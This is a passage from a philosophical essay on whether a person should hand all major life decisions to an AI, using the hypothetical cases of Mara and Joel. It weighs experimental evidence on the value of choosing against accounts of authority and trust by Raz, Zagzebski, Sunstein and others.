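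The third experiment is the closest to Mara's situation because its advisers were computer algorithms. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) analyzed the choices of 50 people recruited through University College London. On each trial, participants saw two colored shapes and tried to pick the winner. A correct choice earned £10 in one block of trials and avoided a £10 loss in the other. The winning shapes were random, so participants guessed right half the time. After 120 trials, they could hand each new choice to an algorithm whose success rate and fee they knew.

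The experimenters arranged the offers so that someone maximizing money would delegate on half the trials. Participants delegated on about 29 percent, whether they faced gains or losses. They delegated only about 5 percent of the time when choosing for themselves was better, but when delegating was better they kept the choice nearly half the time, so many people are apparently willing to give up money to decide for themselves.

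Some of them thought they were good at it, and on average they put their accuracy at 57 percent when it was really 50. After allowing for each person's own estimate, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues calculated that the average participant would give up an expected £2.50 per trial to keep control over a gain, and £3.53 to keep control over a loss. At those amounts, people would have been equally willing to decide or delegate. They actually lost much less, around 70 pence a trial, because many of the offers didn't require a choice between control and money.

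Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also believe that participants knew what they were giving up, because participants' estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. This is fairly weak evidence, since a person can know that she chose correctly about 70 percent of the time without knowing which choices were wrong, or that she made them because she liked being in control.

### The newest and largest test

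In all three experiments, the researchers had to infer the value of control by comparing unequal bets. Freundt and colleagues instead made the options equal for each person beforehand. The 1,422 online participants first made ten choices between two lotteries. After each choice, a computer adjusted the top prize of one lottery, keeping the other fixed, to find the prize at which the participant had no preference between them. The participant could then either choose between these two lotteries, paying a fee or receiving a bonus that varied from round to round, or let an anonymous stranger choose. The stranger received the same pay whatever happened.

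About 54 percent of participants were willing to pay to choose for themselves, 27 percent would pay to have the stranger choose, and 19 percent would pay nothing either way. Those who wanted to choose would pay an average of 14 percent of the lottery's value, and those who wanted to delegate would pay 9 percent. The average over everyone was 5 percent in favor of choosing.

The participants who kept the choice and then had to make it split almost evenly, with 49.3 percent taking one lottery and 50.7 percent the other. This suggests that people weren't paying to choose just because they liked one lottery better. Restricting the analysis to the most consistent half of the sample made little difference to the results. When Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a Swiss laboratory with students and higher stakes, 46 percent would pay to choose and 23 percent would pay to delegate.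 The difference from the online average was not statistically significant.

The amounts were tiny, averaging less than seven pence online, and people may be willing to pay that much just for a little fun. Still, the wish to decide seems common well beyond students and paid survey-takers. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, used the method with large samples of the general population in nine countries and found the preference widespread, although its strength differed starkly between countries.

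It is less clear whether people who pay for a choice between lotteries have anything like Mara's wish to be someone who runs her own life. In the first study, how much participants paid was unrelated to their scores on standard questionnaires about how free and in control people feel, though this may only mean that feeling free is different from wanting to choose. In the nine-country study, however, people who placed more value on self-reliance and personal identity had a stronger preference for choosing. This suggests a link between wanting to make decisions and wanting to be a certain kind of person, but it is a correlation within countries, and neither study included questions about people's lives as a whole.

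### Other reasons to keep a choice

A positive *d* shows that someone cares about something besides the results, but not what that is. One possibility is a dislike of vague odds. People generally know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, so they may keep a decision to avoid odds they can't judge well. Owens and colleagues tested this in their earlier version by telling some participants a good deal about the partner, including his score on a practice quiz and how many earlier participants had answered his question correctly. In the group with the most information, the overall excess of bets on oneself was only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups, but the average premium per person was higher. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to a handful of people in that group who repeatedly bet against themselves, and conclude that vagueness isn't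 the cause. That conclusion should be tentative, because the group had only 26 people. Vague odds can't explain the newer lottery result, because someone who is indifferent between two lotteries has no reason to worry about which one a stranger will pick.

Overconfidence is another possible explanation, and all the experimenters who measured it found some. But the usual correction for it may be too large. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* reports that, when asked by one standard method, people overstated their chances of success by 18 percent because they wanted to bet on themselves, and that at least 68 percent of what looked like overconfidence was deliberate. If this happened in the quiz experiment, some of the wish for control was counted as overconfidence, and the true premium is larger than the published one. Owens and colleagues expected an error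 in the same direction.

People may also object to *someone else* deciding more than they enjoy deciding themselves. When Freundt and colleagues let participants delegate to a coin toss instead of a person, the average premium fell by half, although 47 percent would still pay to choose. So people seem to pay partly to keep others from deciding for them. In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann found something similar for losses, where people who disliked interference put a higher value on deciding. An AI that runs someone's life reaches verdicts about her as a person would, but, as with a coin toss, she may not feel that anybody is meddling.

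*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* offers a different explanation, that people want to have played a part in what happens to them. It cites earlier research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could have a small effect on the prediction. If authorship is what matters, Mara might be satisfied with much less than full control, such as a say in which three towns the AI considers, though the current offer wouldn't give her even that.

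Freundt and colleagues also can't rule out that some people dislike leaving a choice between equally good options to chance. To such people, a stranger's pick is random, so they would pay to choose even if they didn't value autonomy at all.

The evidence on losses is also more mixed than the shape experiment implies. *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) found that having a choice made people more satisfied with money they gained but no more satisfied with money they lost. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a premium on choosing of about the same size for gains and losses. The two findings are compatible, since people can insist on deciding and still get no comfort from it when things go badly. Mara may very much want to choose her operation herself, but having chosen it may not console her if it fails.

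### Paying not to decide

The 27 percent who paid a stranger to choose for them are the people in these experiments most like Joel. They wanted to delegate even though the stranger couldn't get them a better outcome, so they can't have been looking for better judgment. They were more likely paying for relief from having to choose.

*Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, a study of when people pass decisions on, treats delegation as potentially both good and bad for the person delegating, who escapes responsibility for the outcome but also gives up control. Mara and Joel may both want to keep control and to avoid responsibility, and differ only in which desire is stronger.

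Other people delegate because they expect to do better. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* reports that people who were ineffective at making decisions gave up their freedom of choice to coercive leaders in return for economic security. The trade is understandable, but they would have had no reason to put up with the leaders if they could have done as well by deciding for themselves.

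None of these experimenters offered a guide who reasons better than the participant but gets them exactly the same result. That offer would test Joel, because paying for such a guide would show that he values good judgment as something to live by. Until someone runs such an experiment, the results are evidence that some people want relief and some want better results, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone wants guidance for its own sake.

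### Asking an AI, and letting it act

Experiments on AI advisers have begun to separate wanting advice from wanting someone else to act on it. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people in the United States and Britain completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three chatbots gave advice on each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favored and based its reasons on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option.

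Asked which chatbot they would consult about a similar decision, participants chose the third in 40 percent of cases, the first in 31 percent and the second in 29 percent. They seem to have liked an adviser that shared their concerns but could still disagree with them. Such an adviser might be very helpful to someone who wanted to make decisions well, but would be of little use to someone who wanted to hand them over.

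The preference weakened when participants considered the same chatbots for new tasks, including replying to an apology, giving money to charity and screening job applicants. The chatbot that shared only their reasons lost about 13 percentage points relative to the one that agreed with them on everything. Most of this shift appeared when participants were only choosing which chatbot to consult about a new task, and it didn't grow as the chatbot's power increased, so the power to carry out its verdicts doesn't seem to explain most of it. The researchers also caution that autonomy can't explain the whole shift, because participants had read the chatbots' answers in the first part but had to guess them in the second. People who have to guess how an adviser will behave may well prefer one that has agreed with them before.

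The results on refusal are clearer. Participants turned down all three chatbots in 12 percent of choices about whom to consult, 27 percent about who should draft a message and 38 percent about who should act for them. The drafting tasks were different, but consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the rise from 12 to 38 percent reflects the chatbot's larger role. Participants whose values were more sharply defined were more likely to refuse advice and drafts, but not significantly more likely to refuse to let a chatbot act.

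This still isn't the equal-results test, because the study doesn't show whether a person who refuses to let a chatbot answer an apology wants to do it herself or expects the chatbot to do it badly. The tasks were also imaginary, so participants didn't face the consequences of a bad reply. The figures can also support the opposite reading, since participants picked a chatbot and let it go ahead in 62 percent of the choices about acting.

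*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzes 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and fewer than a quarter of respondents asked for any other single value. But respondents were asked how an AI should behave, not whether it should choose their job or cast their vote, so those who wanted a truthful AI might want it to give them information or to make decisions for them. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Jussupow and colleagues, which found that people prefer systems that advise and have limited power to act, and that they favor human involvement even without evidence that it improves the outcome. The second finding looks like the kind of preference the equal-results test is meant to reveal, although it is a preference for having some human involved, not necessarily oneself.

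### From one choice to a lifetime

The money experiments all put a price on one small decision at a time. The largest prize for a quiz bet was $20, a session lasted at most an hour or two, and a participant who regretted delegating could choose differently on the next trial. Mara and Joel would be handing over thousands of decisions, with no later chance to choose differently.

Multiplying the price people pay to make one choice would be a misleading way to estimate how much they value making many. Someone who pays a few pence to choose between two lotteries might find the hundredth choice tedious and pay to be excused. Someone else might happily delegate her pension, insurance and holidays but refuse to hand over everything, because she wants to run some part of her life. Meemann found that the value people put on deciding changes with the stakes and the risk, even within the narrow range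 that a laboratory can afford.

A price for single decisions doesn't measure how much people value keeping the opportunity to choose. Walker (2020), writing about patients' choices in medicine, argues that philosophers have concentrated too much on the act of choosing, and that sometimes what matters is having the opportunity to choose. If Mara could cancel the arrangement, she would still have that opportunity even if she went ten years without overruling the AI. The actual offer is permanent, so she would lose the opportunity on the day she signed, even if she and the AI never disagreed. None of these experimenters asked what people would pay to keep such an opportunity for life, or to be rid of it.

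## The case for letting the wish to remain self-governing decide

Mara cannot know what life under the AI would be like, but she does know that she would never make another major decision, and she wants to go on making them. The argument for refusing on that ground has five steps:

1. Mara cannot compare the value of life under the AI with the value of a life in which she decides for herself.
2. She can know now that she wants to be the author of her own life.
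3. Handing over control is incompatible with being its author, whatever else follows.
4. When people cannot compare the results of two options, and one option is certain to frustrate a considered preference about how they live, that preference is sufficient reason to choose the other.
5. Mara therefore has sufficient reason to refuse.

A considered preference is one that a person still holds after examining it with the relevant information. "Sufficient" means the preference is enough to make refusing rational, though accepting might be rational too. The argument gives Joel no reason to refuse, because he doesn't want what Mara wants.

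Accepting guarantees that Mara won't have a self-governed life. Refusing leaves one possible, though she might still fall ill, run out of money or spend twenty years doing whatever her boss wants. Mara wants to keep making decisions, and signing would end that even if it were itself a free decision, perhaps the biggest she ever made.

She doesn't have to do everything herself, either. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people would delegate to AI agents in everyday life and at work, found that people preferred to let AI do large parts of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Mara could hand over all her paperwork on those terms and still run her life, but under the contract she would lose the final decision as well.

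### A preference about who to be

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replied to Paul in "What You Can Expect When You Don't Want to Be Expecting" (2015). She holds that preferences about who to be don't have to depend on what an experience is like. A woman may not want to become a mother even if she has no idea how motherhood would feel, or suspects that she would love it. If she objects to becoming a mother in itself, her objection doesn't depend on how motherhood would feel, so she doesn't need to find out.

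Paul accepts that some reasons for a transformative choice have nothing to do with how it would feel. *Choosing to be changed* repeats Barnes's example of a queen who has a child because the throne needs an heir. But the queen's reason is impersonal, and Paul is mainly interested in people who ask what they themselves want. Mara is asking what she wants, and her answer still doesn't depend on how life under the AI would feel.

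Paul also thinks that a rational preference must rest on information about the outcomes. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, illustrates the requirement with two invented ice-cream flavors, Abracadabra and Zoolander. Someone who prefers one without knowing what is in either has an uninformed preference. Mara is more like a vegetarian who doesn't know how Zoolander tastes but objects to it because she has learned that it contains gelatin.

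Friedman also questions Paul's claim that people who decide without imagining the outcome are alienated from their own choice. Friedman sees nothing inauthentic in a woman acting on a strong desire for a child, even if she began to feel it only recently, after meeting her nephew.

Vegetarians normally rule out gelatin however good the ice cream is, but Mara may only prefer running her life to not running it, as some people prefer coffee without sugar. In that case, an unknown but possibly wonderful alternative could still tempt her. Barnes's reply gives Mara a reason she can know about in advance, but she still has to work out how strong it is.

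Her values might also change. If she would stop caring about authorship after ten years under the AI, why should she protect it now? *Choosing to be changed* answers that people who want their decisions to reflect what they value now needn't be guided by values they may later acquire but can't predict or control. They still care about the future, but they plan for a self that grows out of the present one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a more drastic example from Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune fears that he will then lose his ideals, and he asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if he does.

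Mara could regard the contented woman under the AI in the same way, but that seems to go too far. The woman would have the same memories, father and bad knee as Mara. People also often take their later tastes into account, as when they save for retirement. Mara can reasonably give her present values priority, but she has no good reason to treat her later self as a stranger.

### When deciding matters more than being right

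In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could have a duty to submit their will and judgment to someone else's. Part of his answer is that following an authority must help people act on the reasons they already have. He adds an *independence condition*, which requires that the matter be one in which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. This implies that deciding for oneself is more important in some other matters, and in those an authority has no claim to obedience even if it would choose better.

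In Raz's medical example, experts can settle which drugs are safe to sell, because that isn't a personal decision and nobody has to take the drugs. But a patient may well feel that she has to decide for herself whether to undergo a particular treatment. Marriage is a clearer case, because where custom expects people to choose their own spouses, nobody can enter that kind of marriage by following a superior's instructions.

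Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains the condition through Raz's wider view of autonomy, in which people are "part creators of their own moral world". They take on projects, causes and relationships, and these partly determine what is valuable for them. Suppose Mara could be equally happy as a nurse or a furniture maker. The AI might find neither career better for her, because the difference would come from her committing to one of them.

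Raz also warns that people are not fully themselves if agents, automata or superiors make too many of their decisions. He doesn't say how many is too many, but a lifelong contract covering every major decision must exceed the limit.

However, he would not support Mara if she wanted to keep every decision. He thinks people value their own judgment mainly as a way of getting themselves to do what they have reason to do, and that other ways often work too, such as setting alarm clocks or fitting speed limiters to their cars. One reason he gives for people to decide for themselves is that they need the practice, since they often have nobody else to rely on. This is why parents let children make choices that the parents could make better. An AI that was always available would make this reason much weaker.

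Under Raz's condition, Mara would judge each part of the contract separately. She might let the AI choose her pension, where getting it right matters most, and keep decisions about medical treatment and work. In some cases she might find no answer, because Raz allows that the importance of deciding for oneself and the importance of being right can be impossible to compare. The offer is all or nothing, though, so she has to refuse all of it to keep the decisions that are important for her to make herself. That is a good reason to refuse, but it wouldn't apply if the AI offered to take only the pension.

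### What people get from choosing

In "The Significance of Choice" (1988), Scanlon distinguishes three reasons for wanting outcomes to depend on one's choices. Choice has *instrumental* value when it helps people get what they will like. A diner who is sober and knows the food usually enjoys dinner more if he orders it himself than if a stranger orders for him. An AI with a good enough record of choosing for people would weaken this reason, or turn it into a reason to defer.

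Choice has *demonstrative* value when the result expresses something about the person who chose. A man buying his wife an anniversary present wants it to show how he feels about her, so he shouldn't simply send an expert shopper, even if the expert would find something nicer. Suppose Mara moves to a smaller town to be near her father. If the AI had made that decision for her, her father would get the same visits, but the move would no longer show that she had put him before her career. He might well care about that, and so might she.

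*Symbolic* value depends on what other people would infer. Where people normally expect adults to choose their own spouses, someone whose parents choose for her may seem incapable of choosing, which can be humiliating. Mara might feel the same way if she were the only person on her street with an AI in charge. But if all her neighbors had signed too, nobody would think less of her, and this reason for governing herself would largely disappear.

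The demonstrative reason supports Mara best because a more accurate AI would not weaken it. It applies to some choices much more than others, since few people express anything through their choice of savings account. Like Raz's condition, it is strongest for decisions about work, home and relationships. The contract explicitly covers work and home, but not relationships.

### When someone cannot bring herself to sign

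Frankfurt's idea of volitional necessity, in which people care about something so deeply that they cannot will otherwise, could make the argument unnecessary. *Choosing to be changed* discusses Frankfurt's example of Martin Luther, who said he could do nothing but stand by his beliefs. Luther's commitments made every alternative unthinkable, so he did not need to imagine how the consequences would feel. If Mara is like Luther, she will refuse whether or not anyone can state her premises.

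But being unable to do something isn't always a reason not to do it. A man terrified of needles may be unable to let a nurse vaccinate him, but that doesn't show he should stay unvaccinated. Unlike him, Mara wouldn't want to lose her inability, but she could still be mistaken, since a cult member might also be unable to leave and glad of it.

Volitional necessity is best used as evidence of how deeply Mara holds her preference. If she cannot bring herself to sign, authorship clearly matters more to her than having her coffee without sugar. *Choosing to be changed* connects this depth with integrity, understood as acting in line with what one really values, whatever the experience is like. On that view, signing would compromise Mara's integrity immediately, before the AI had made any decisions.

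### Is it only habit?

Mara has run her own life since she was eighteen, so she may just be attached to what she knows. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses a related problem with asking parents whether to have children. People can reasonably be glad of the life they have even if another would have been better. A mother who loves her son won't wish him away, but her gladness is poor evidence about how her life would have gone without children. Mara's pleasure in running her own life could mislead her in the same way.

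Mara can test whether her wish to govern herself is just habit by imagining that an AI had run everything for her until she was thirty and then offered her control. If she thinks she would want to take it, the wish may be more than habit. The test isn't very reliable, because that life would have given her different tastes, and she has to guess at them. Teenagers provide some real evidence, since other people have made decisions for them all their lives and many are impatient to take over, though some may just think their parents decide badly.

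A trial year would be better than either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ullmann-Margalit suggests approaching such decisions gradually where possible, as couples do when they live together before marrying. If the AI offered Mara a year with a guaranteed exit, her lack of experience would be a reason to consider trying it, though even a year might change her tastes. But the actual offer has no exit, and her lack of experience is a poor reason to commit for life.

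### Is it really a forecast?

Mara may want to decide because she expects to decide well. If so, her wish depends on the results she can't compare, and the argument fails at the second step. She can answer this objection only if she would still want to decide when the results were equal, as many people did in the money experiments.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) provides some further evidence that people feel a loss of control and don't only predict one. In its experiment, people who read about the benefits of using AI for routine government tasks trusted government more than people who read about purely human management, but felt less in control. So hearing about AI's benefits doesn't automatically restore a sense of control. The experiment is weaker evidence that people value control for itself, because people can notice that they have lost control without minding.

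In practice, Mara's wish is probably mixed. She can set aside the part that rests on expecting better decisions and ask whether she still cares enough about the rest to refuse. The argument depends only on the rest, so she shouldn't count the strength of the whole wish in its favor.

### What if other people pay for it?

Suppose Mara gives her father his medicines and sometimes gets the doses wrong. The AI would catch errors that could kill him. If she refused to defer to it because she wanted to govern her own life, he could reasonably object.

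*Choosing to be changed* argues that people who make transformative choices should often have reasons that those directly affected could accept. Raz goes further and thinks there can be a moral duty to yield. At the scene of an accident, saving lives may require one person to coordinate the rescue, and everyone else should let that person take charge. He denies that yielding in this way threatens anyone's capacity to lead an autonomous life.

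This suggests that Mara would usually do well to let the AI manage the medicines and still decide for herself where she lives and what she does for work. Her wish to govern herself gives her no reason to keep making dangerous mistakes with someone else's pills.

The answer doesn't work if the AI will protect her father only in exchange for control of her whole life. Perhaps she doesn't owe him that much, but that depends on her duties to him, and her wish to be a certain kind of person can't settle it. The argument's fourth step therefore needs a restriction. A preference about how one lives can be sufficient only when refusing doesn't place serious burdens on others that they could reasonably object to.

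### Is it a local ideal?

People in other times and places have put family, religious duty or obedience above running their own lives. *Who are you?* says that an ideal of rational self-mastery appears in Western, liberal and capitalist cultures, but also appeals to a part of everyone that longs for control, especially when people feel vulnerable. The nine-country study by Freundt and Herz fits both claims.

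Mara can accept that she learned to value authorship from the people around her. She also learned from them what friendship requires, but she doesn't conclude from this that her friends are unimportant. A preference can come from a culture and still be one she has examined and wants to live by. Friedman's point about the nephew supports this, because a desire's origin doesn't by itself make acting on it inauthentic.

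The objection does limit what Mara can say to other people. If she had grown up where parents choose spouses and grown children consult them about work, she might feel that she had to make fewer decisions herself. The argument doesn't show that such a life is worse, or that Joel is making a mistake. The objection also means that she should check how much of her preference is about status. If she would happily sign once everyone else had, she cared more about avoiding embarrassment than about running her own life.

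### A mistake that Mara would regret

Suppose Mara refuses the offer. At fifty-two she learns she has a small tumor that a surgeon could remove. Her mother died after an operation, so Mara puts off the surgery for a year. By then the cancer has spread, and she bitterly regrets waiting. The AI would have booked the surgery the week of the scan.

If somebody could tell her today about the tumor, she could resolve to have the operation and wouldn't need the contract. The case is hard only if she knows that she may make some grave mistake but doesn't know which one. If she can still ask the AI for advice after refusing the contract, signing it protects her only from mistakes she would make despite that advice. That protection is worth having, because people ignore good advice, particularly when they are frightened.

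Mara might also regret delaying the operation and still be glad that the decision was hers, just as someone who marries badly can wish she had chosen better without wishing that her parents had chosen for her. If so, Mara's regret doesn't count against her having refused the offer.

She might, however, regret refusing the AI. She can't dismiss this regret as she might dismiss the approval of a later self whom the AI had changed, because she never accepted the offer and may be judging her decision by the values she holds now. Her best reply is that regret after a disaster is a poor guide to whether the earlier decision was reasonable. A careful driver who meets a landslide on the coast road will wish she had gone inland, but she may have had good reason to take the coast road.

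This defense works only if the risk was reasonable to begin with. Suppose good studies showed that one in three people like Mara makes a fatal medical mistake that the AI would prevent. She would then know much of what the argument assumes she cannot know, and she would have to weigh it. Because death would end the life she wants to run, her wish for authorship also gives her a reason to accept some protection, such as letting the AI overrule her if she is about to turn down lifesaving treatment. This would be rather like one of Raz's speed limiters, which still let the driver choose where to go.

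If Mara could have this protection only by giving up every other major decision, her wish for authorship might no longer be enough to justify refusing it. Kirby notes that, for Raz, other reasons can outweigh the value of autonomy. Even then, refusing wouldn't be plainly irrational, because some patients knowingly choose a shorter life to stay in charge of it. But Mara would need to care about authorship that much, and to say so knowing the one-in-three figure.

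The argument is much stronger when she could live with the mistake. Suppose she puts her savings into a restaurant, against the AI's advice, and it closes after eighteen months. She may regret it for years, but she can foresee now that running her own life will include some failures of this size and still reasonably refuse the offer.

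## The case for letting the wish to defer to better judgment decide

Joel's argument for accepting also starts from a wish about how his life is governed, but it needs a claim about the AI as well:

1. Joel has reason to act well, both for his own sake and for the people his decisions affect.
2. The AI judges better than he does what acting well requires.
3. He has reflected on this and wants the better judgment to guide him.
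4. Deferring to the AI would therefore carry out his considered will.
5. He therefore has sufficient reason to accept.

Joel wants to follow better judgment, which is different from wanting to do whatever the AI wills, a distinction the philosopher Michael Garnett emphasizes. If the AI turned out to be worse than Joel at judging what makes a job worth having, he would have signed without getting what he wanted. He therefore can't be certain that signing would satisfy his wish, whereas Mara can be certain that it would frustrate hers, because her wish doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

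### Acting better on one's own reasons

Raz's theory of authority explains why better judgment might be a reason to defer. According to his *normal justification thesis*, someone normally has authority over Joel if he would better follow the reasons he already has by obeying their directives than by relying on his own assessment. Joel's reasons might be that his back hurts, he has little money and he can't take much time off work. Kirby explains that Raz also requires the authority to base its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons. An AI that sent Joel to a clinic because the clinic paid the AI's maker would fail this requirement, even if the clinic was good. Raz makes an exception, which Mara relied on, for matters that people should decide for themselves.

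An authority's directive replaces Joel's weighing of the reasons. Suppose he faces ten decisions about treating his back, and would get six right by himself while the AI would get nine right. If he follows the AI only when he agrees with it, he does what he would have done anyway and still gets six. To get nine, he has to follow it even when he disagrees, unless he can tell which decision it got wrong. Raz therefore thinks a directive gives people both a reason to do as it says and an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on considerations that point the other way. Joel can still think about those considerations as long as he doesn't act on them.

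Raz thinks people can follow an authority without giving up on reason, because their own judgment tells them to do it, as it does when they take advice or keep a promise. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that complying better with one's own reasons by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority. An accountant who would manage Joel's money perfectly doesn't gain a right to order him to save just because of that skill. That seems correct, but Joel only needs a good reason to follow the AI, and he can have one even if the AI has no right to his obedience.

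A more serious problem for Joel's argument is that his wish hardly matters on Raz's theory. If following the AI would make Joel act better, he has a reason to follow it whether or not he longs for guidance, and if it wouldn't, the longing doesn't give him one. Kirby reports that consent and respect can't generally justify an authority that fails Raz's other conditions, although they can be enough when it only just falls short. On this account, Joel should accept guidance mainly because the AI's judgment is better, and only marginally because he wants to be guided.

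Joel's wish to defer can count for more in cases where Raz thinks the importance of deciding for oneself can't be compared with that of being right. It could then be reasonable for Mara to keep the decision and for Joel to give it to the AI. But the AI must still be more likely to get the decision right than he is, or Joel would gain nothing by deferring.

### Trusting oneself enough to trust someone else

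Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, gives a larger role to the person's own reflection. She wants to show that believing something on authority is compatible with governing oneself, and that self-government can even require it. She starts from the fact that nobody can check their memory, senses and reasoning without using them, so people have to trust these faculties to some extent. Their only test of a belief's truth is whether it keeps surviving *conscientious reflection*, roughly their most careful effort to get things right.

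Zagzebski argues that if Joel trusts his own faculties, he must, to be consistent, place the same basic trust in other people's. Another person's belief always gives him some reason to share it, although other evidence may easily defeat that reason. If he conscientiously judges that someone is more likely than he is to reach the truth, he should let that person's belief replace his own reasons, as directives do in Raz's account.

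Suppose Joel reviews the five apartments he has rented and finds that he chose four in a burst of enthusiasm and regretted it. His sister had warned him against all four. If he trusts his review of the evidence, he should also trust her about the sixth apartment. If he insisted on his own impression of it, he would be ignoring what he had carefully concluded about his impressions.

This argument applies less directly to an AI. Zagzebski argues that trusting ourselves gives us reason to trust others partly because they are similar to us, and Joel has less reason to assume that an AI forms judgments the way he does. But he could still conclude from its track record that it is more likely to be right, which would be enough for the later part of her argument.

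Zagzebski offers two tests for when to believe on authority. Joel can ask whether believing what the authority believes makes him more likely to form true beliefs, or more likely to form beliefs that will survive his own conscientious reflection. The second test looks useful for questions whose answers can't be checked, such as whether he should have children. But the AI may influence that reflection. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that an AI can change its user's beliefs, preferences or goals, and so change the standard by which the user judges it. If ten years of guidance made Joel less critical, the AI's verdicts would easily survive his reflection, whether or not they were good.

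Other philosophers have questioned whether an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that this has problematic results when the two already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. If Joel and his doctor both think smoking is ruining his lungs, it would be odd for him to discard what he knows about lungs and rely only on the doctor's word. Raz's account of action avoids this oddity because his exclusionary reasons leave people free to act on any reason that supports the directive. The objection also matters less for Joel, who needs the AI mainly when he disagrees with it.

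### Choosing how to choose

Signing the contract would be a *second-order decision*. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999), in *Second-Order Decisions*, use this term for choosing a strategy that reduces the burden of later decisions or the risk of getting them wrong. Such strategies include adopting a rule (such as never drinking before dinner), tossing a coin, taking small steps and delegating to someone else.

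A second-order decision is a decision about how to decide, which is quite different from a second-order desire. In a later chapter also titled *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) describes a friend who hated choosing and asked him to pick the restaurant for their lunch. The friend had made a second-order decision without needing any view about which of his desires should move him. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has such a view but may have no strategy. The two can also go together, as when a gambler who wants his desire to save money to prevail adopts a rule against betting. Joel's contract would be similar if he signed it so that his wish to follow good advice would beat his urge to argue.

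Sunstein recommends weighing the burden of making decisions against the harm from mistakes, though he warns that no single scale measures them all. Delegation can make sense for people who lack expertise or dread responsibility, if they have a trustworthy delegate. But when people lack reliable information and have reason to fear unexpected harm, he favors small steps they can reverse, such as taking night classes before committing to a career in law.

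As evidence, he cites computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Participants tried to help the inhabitants of a simulated region through measures such as drilling wells and improving the care of cattle. Most of them eventually caused a disaster because they did not foresee how one change would affect everything else. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps.

Joel lacks information in much the same way, since he can't foresee how handing over one part of his life would affect the others. Sunstein adds that people who delegate usually keep the power to end the arrangement, and that knowing this may be enough to keep a delegate from making mistakes. The contract takes that power away. Since Joel, like Mara, could get the AI's advice without signing, the contract would mainly protect him from his own stubbornness. That protection has some value because he argues with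 his advisers, but only if he should defer to the AI when they disagree.

### Choosing the judge

Joel wants guidance because he doubts his own judgment, but he has to use that judgment to decide that the AI's is better. He could ask his sister to decide for him, but then he would have to judge whether she was good at assessing AIs. Raz accepts that an authority must be knowable. Kirby explains that people can use an authority reliably only if they can form reliable beliefs about who has it, after as much inquiry as the matter's importance warrants. Placani criticizes Raz's theory on the basis of this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

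The difficulty can sometimes be overcome, because recognizing a good judge is often easier than being one. Someone who plays chess badly can see from a tournament table who plays well, and a patient who can't perform an operation can compare two surgeons' complication rates. Joel can use the AI's record in the same way.

But a track record covers only questions whose answers somebody can check. Benk and Sokol distinguish *small-world* problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are well defined, from *large-world* problems, in which people know their goals and the possible outcomes only in part, or can't know them. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The AI was right about the distance, but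 its accuracy couldn't show that distance was the right thing to ask about. Similarly, an AI might know exactly which of two towns has lower rents, but Joel has to decide whether to leave the town where all his friends live.

Joel could ask the AI whether it is a good judge of such things. It is honest, so it wouldn't try to deceive him, but it could still be mistaken about its own limits. If he took its word, he would be assuming the reliability he was trying to establish. Joel can't check his own faculties without circularity either, as Zagzebski says, but he has to use them, whereas he can live without the AI. So having to trust himself gives him no reason to trust the AI without independent evidence.

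Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out how much trust a person would need in order to hand over any decision whatever. They assume that the person and the AI both maximize expected utility. If the two also share the same values, the person needs what earlier work by Dorst and colleagues calls *total trust*. For Joel, this means that for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

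$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{Joel}}\left[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}(X) \geq t\right] \geq t$$

The left-hand side is what Joel expects *X* to be once he learns that the AI expects it to be at least *t*. If *X* is his income next year and he learns that the AI expects at least £30,000, he must expect at least £30,000 too. The same must hold for his health, friendships and anything else that could matter to a decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the AI's values may differ from his, he also needs near-perfect alignment. That means that once he learned what the AI believed and valued, he would have to agree with its preferences between actions across the whole range of decisions.

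Narrower delegation requires far less. In one example from Herrmann and colleagues, a person thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain and is about to be offered a bet on it. She believes the AI is so underconfident that it puts the chance at 60 percent only when rain is certain, and at 40 percent only when rain is impossible. She therefore disagrees with both forecasts. Yet she can expect to do at least as well on any bet by letting the AI decide as by deciding herself, and better on some. Herrmann and colleagues also mention investors who use financial advisers despite resenting their fees, because the advisers' competence makes up for the difference in interests.

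Joel's contract doesn't cover every decision, but it covers enough of his life to require almost total trust. Herrmann and colleagues allow that a capable but imperfectly aligned AI could still be the better choice on average, because it may have options that a person lacks. But to use that argument, Joel would have to estimate the value of life under the AI, which he has trouble doing.

### Extending trust gradually

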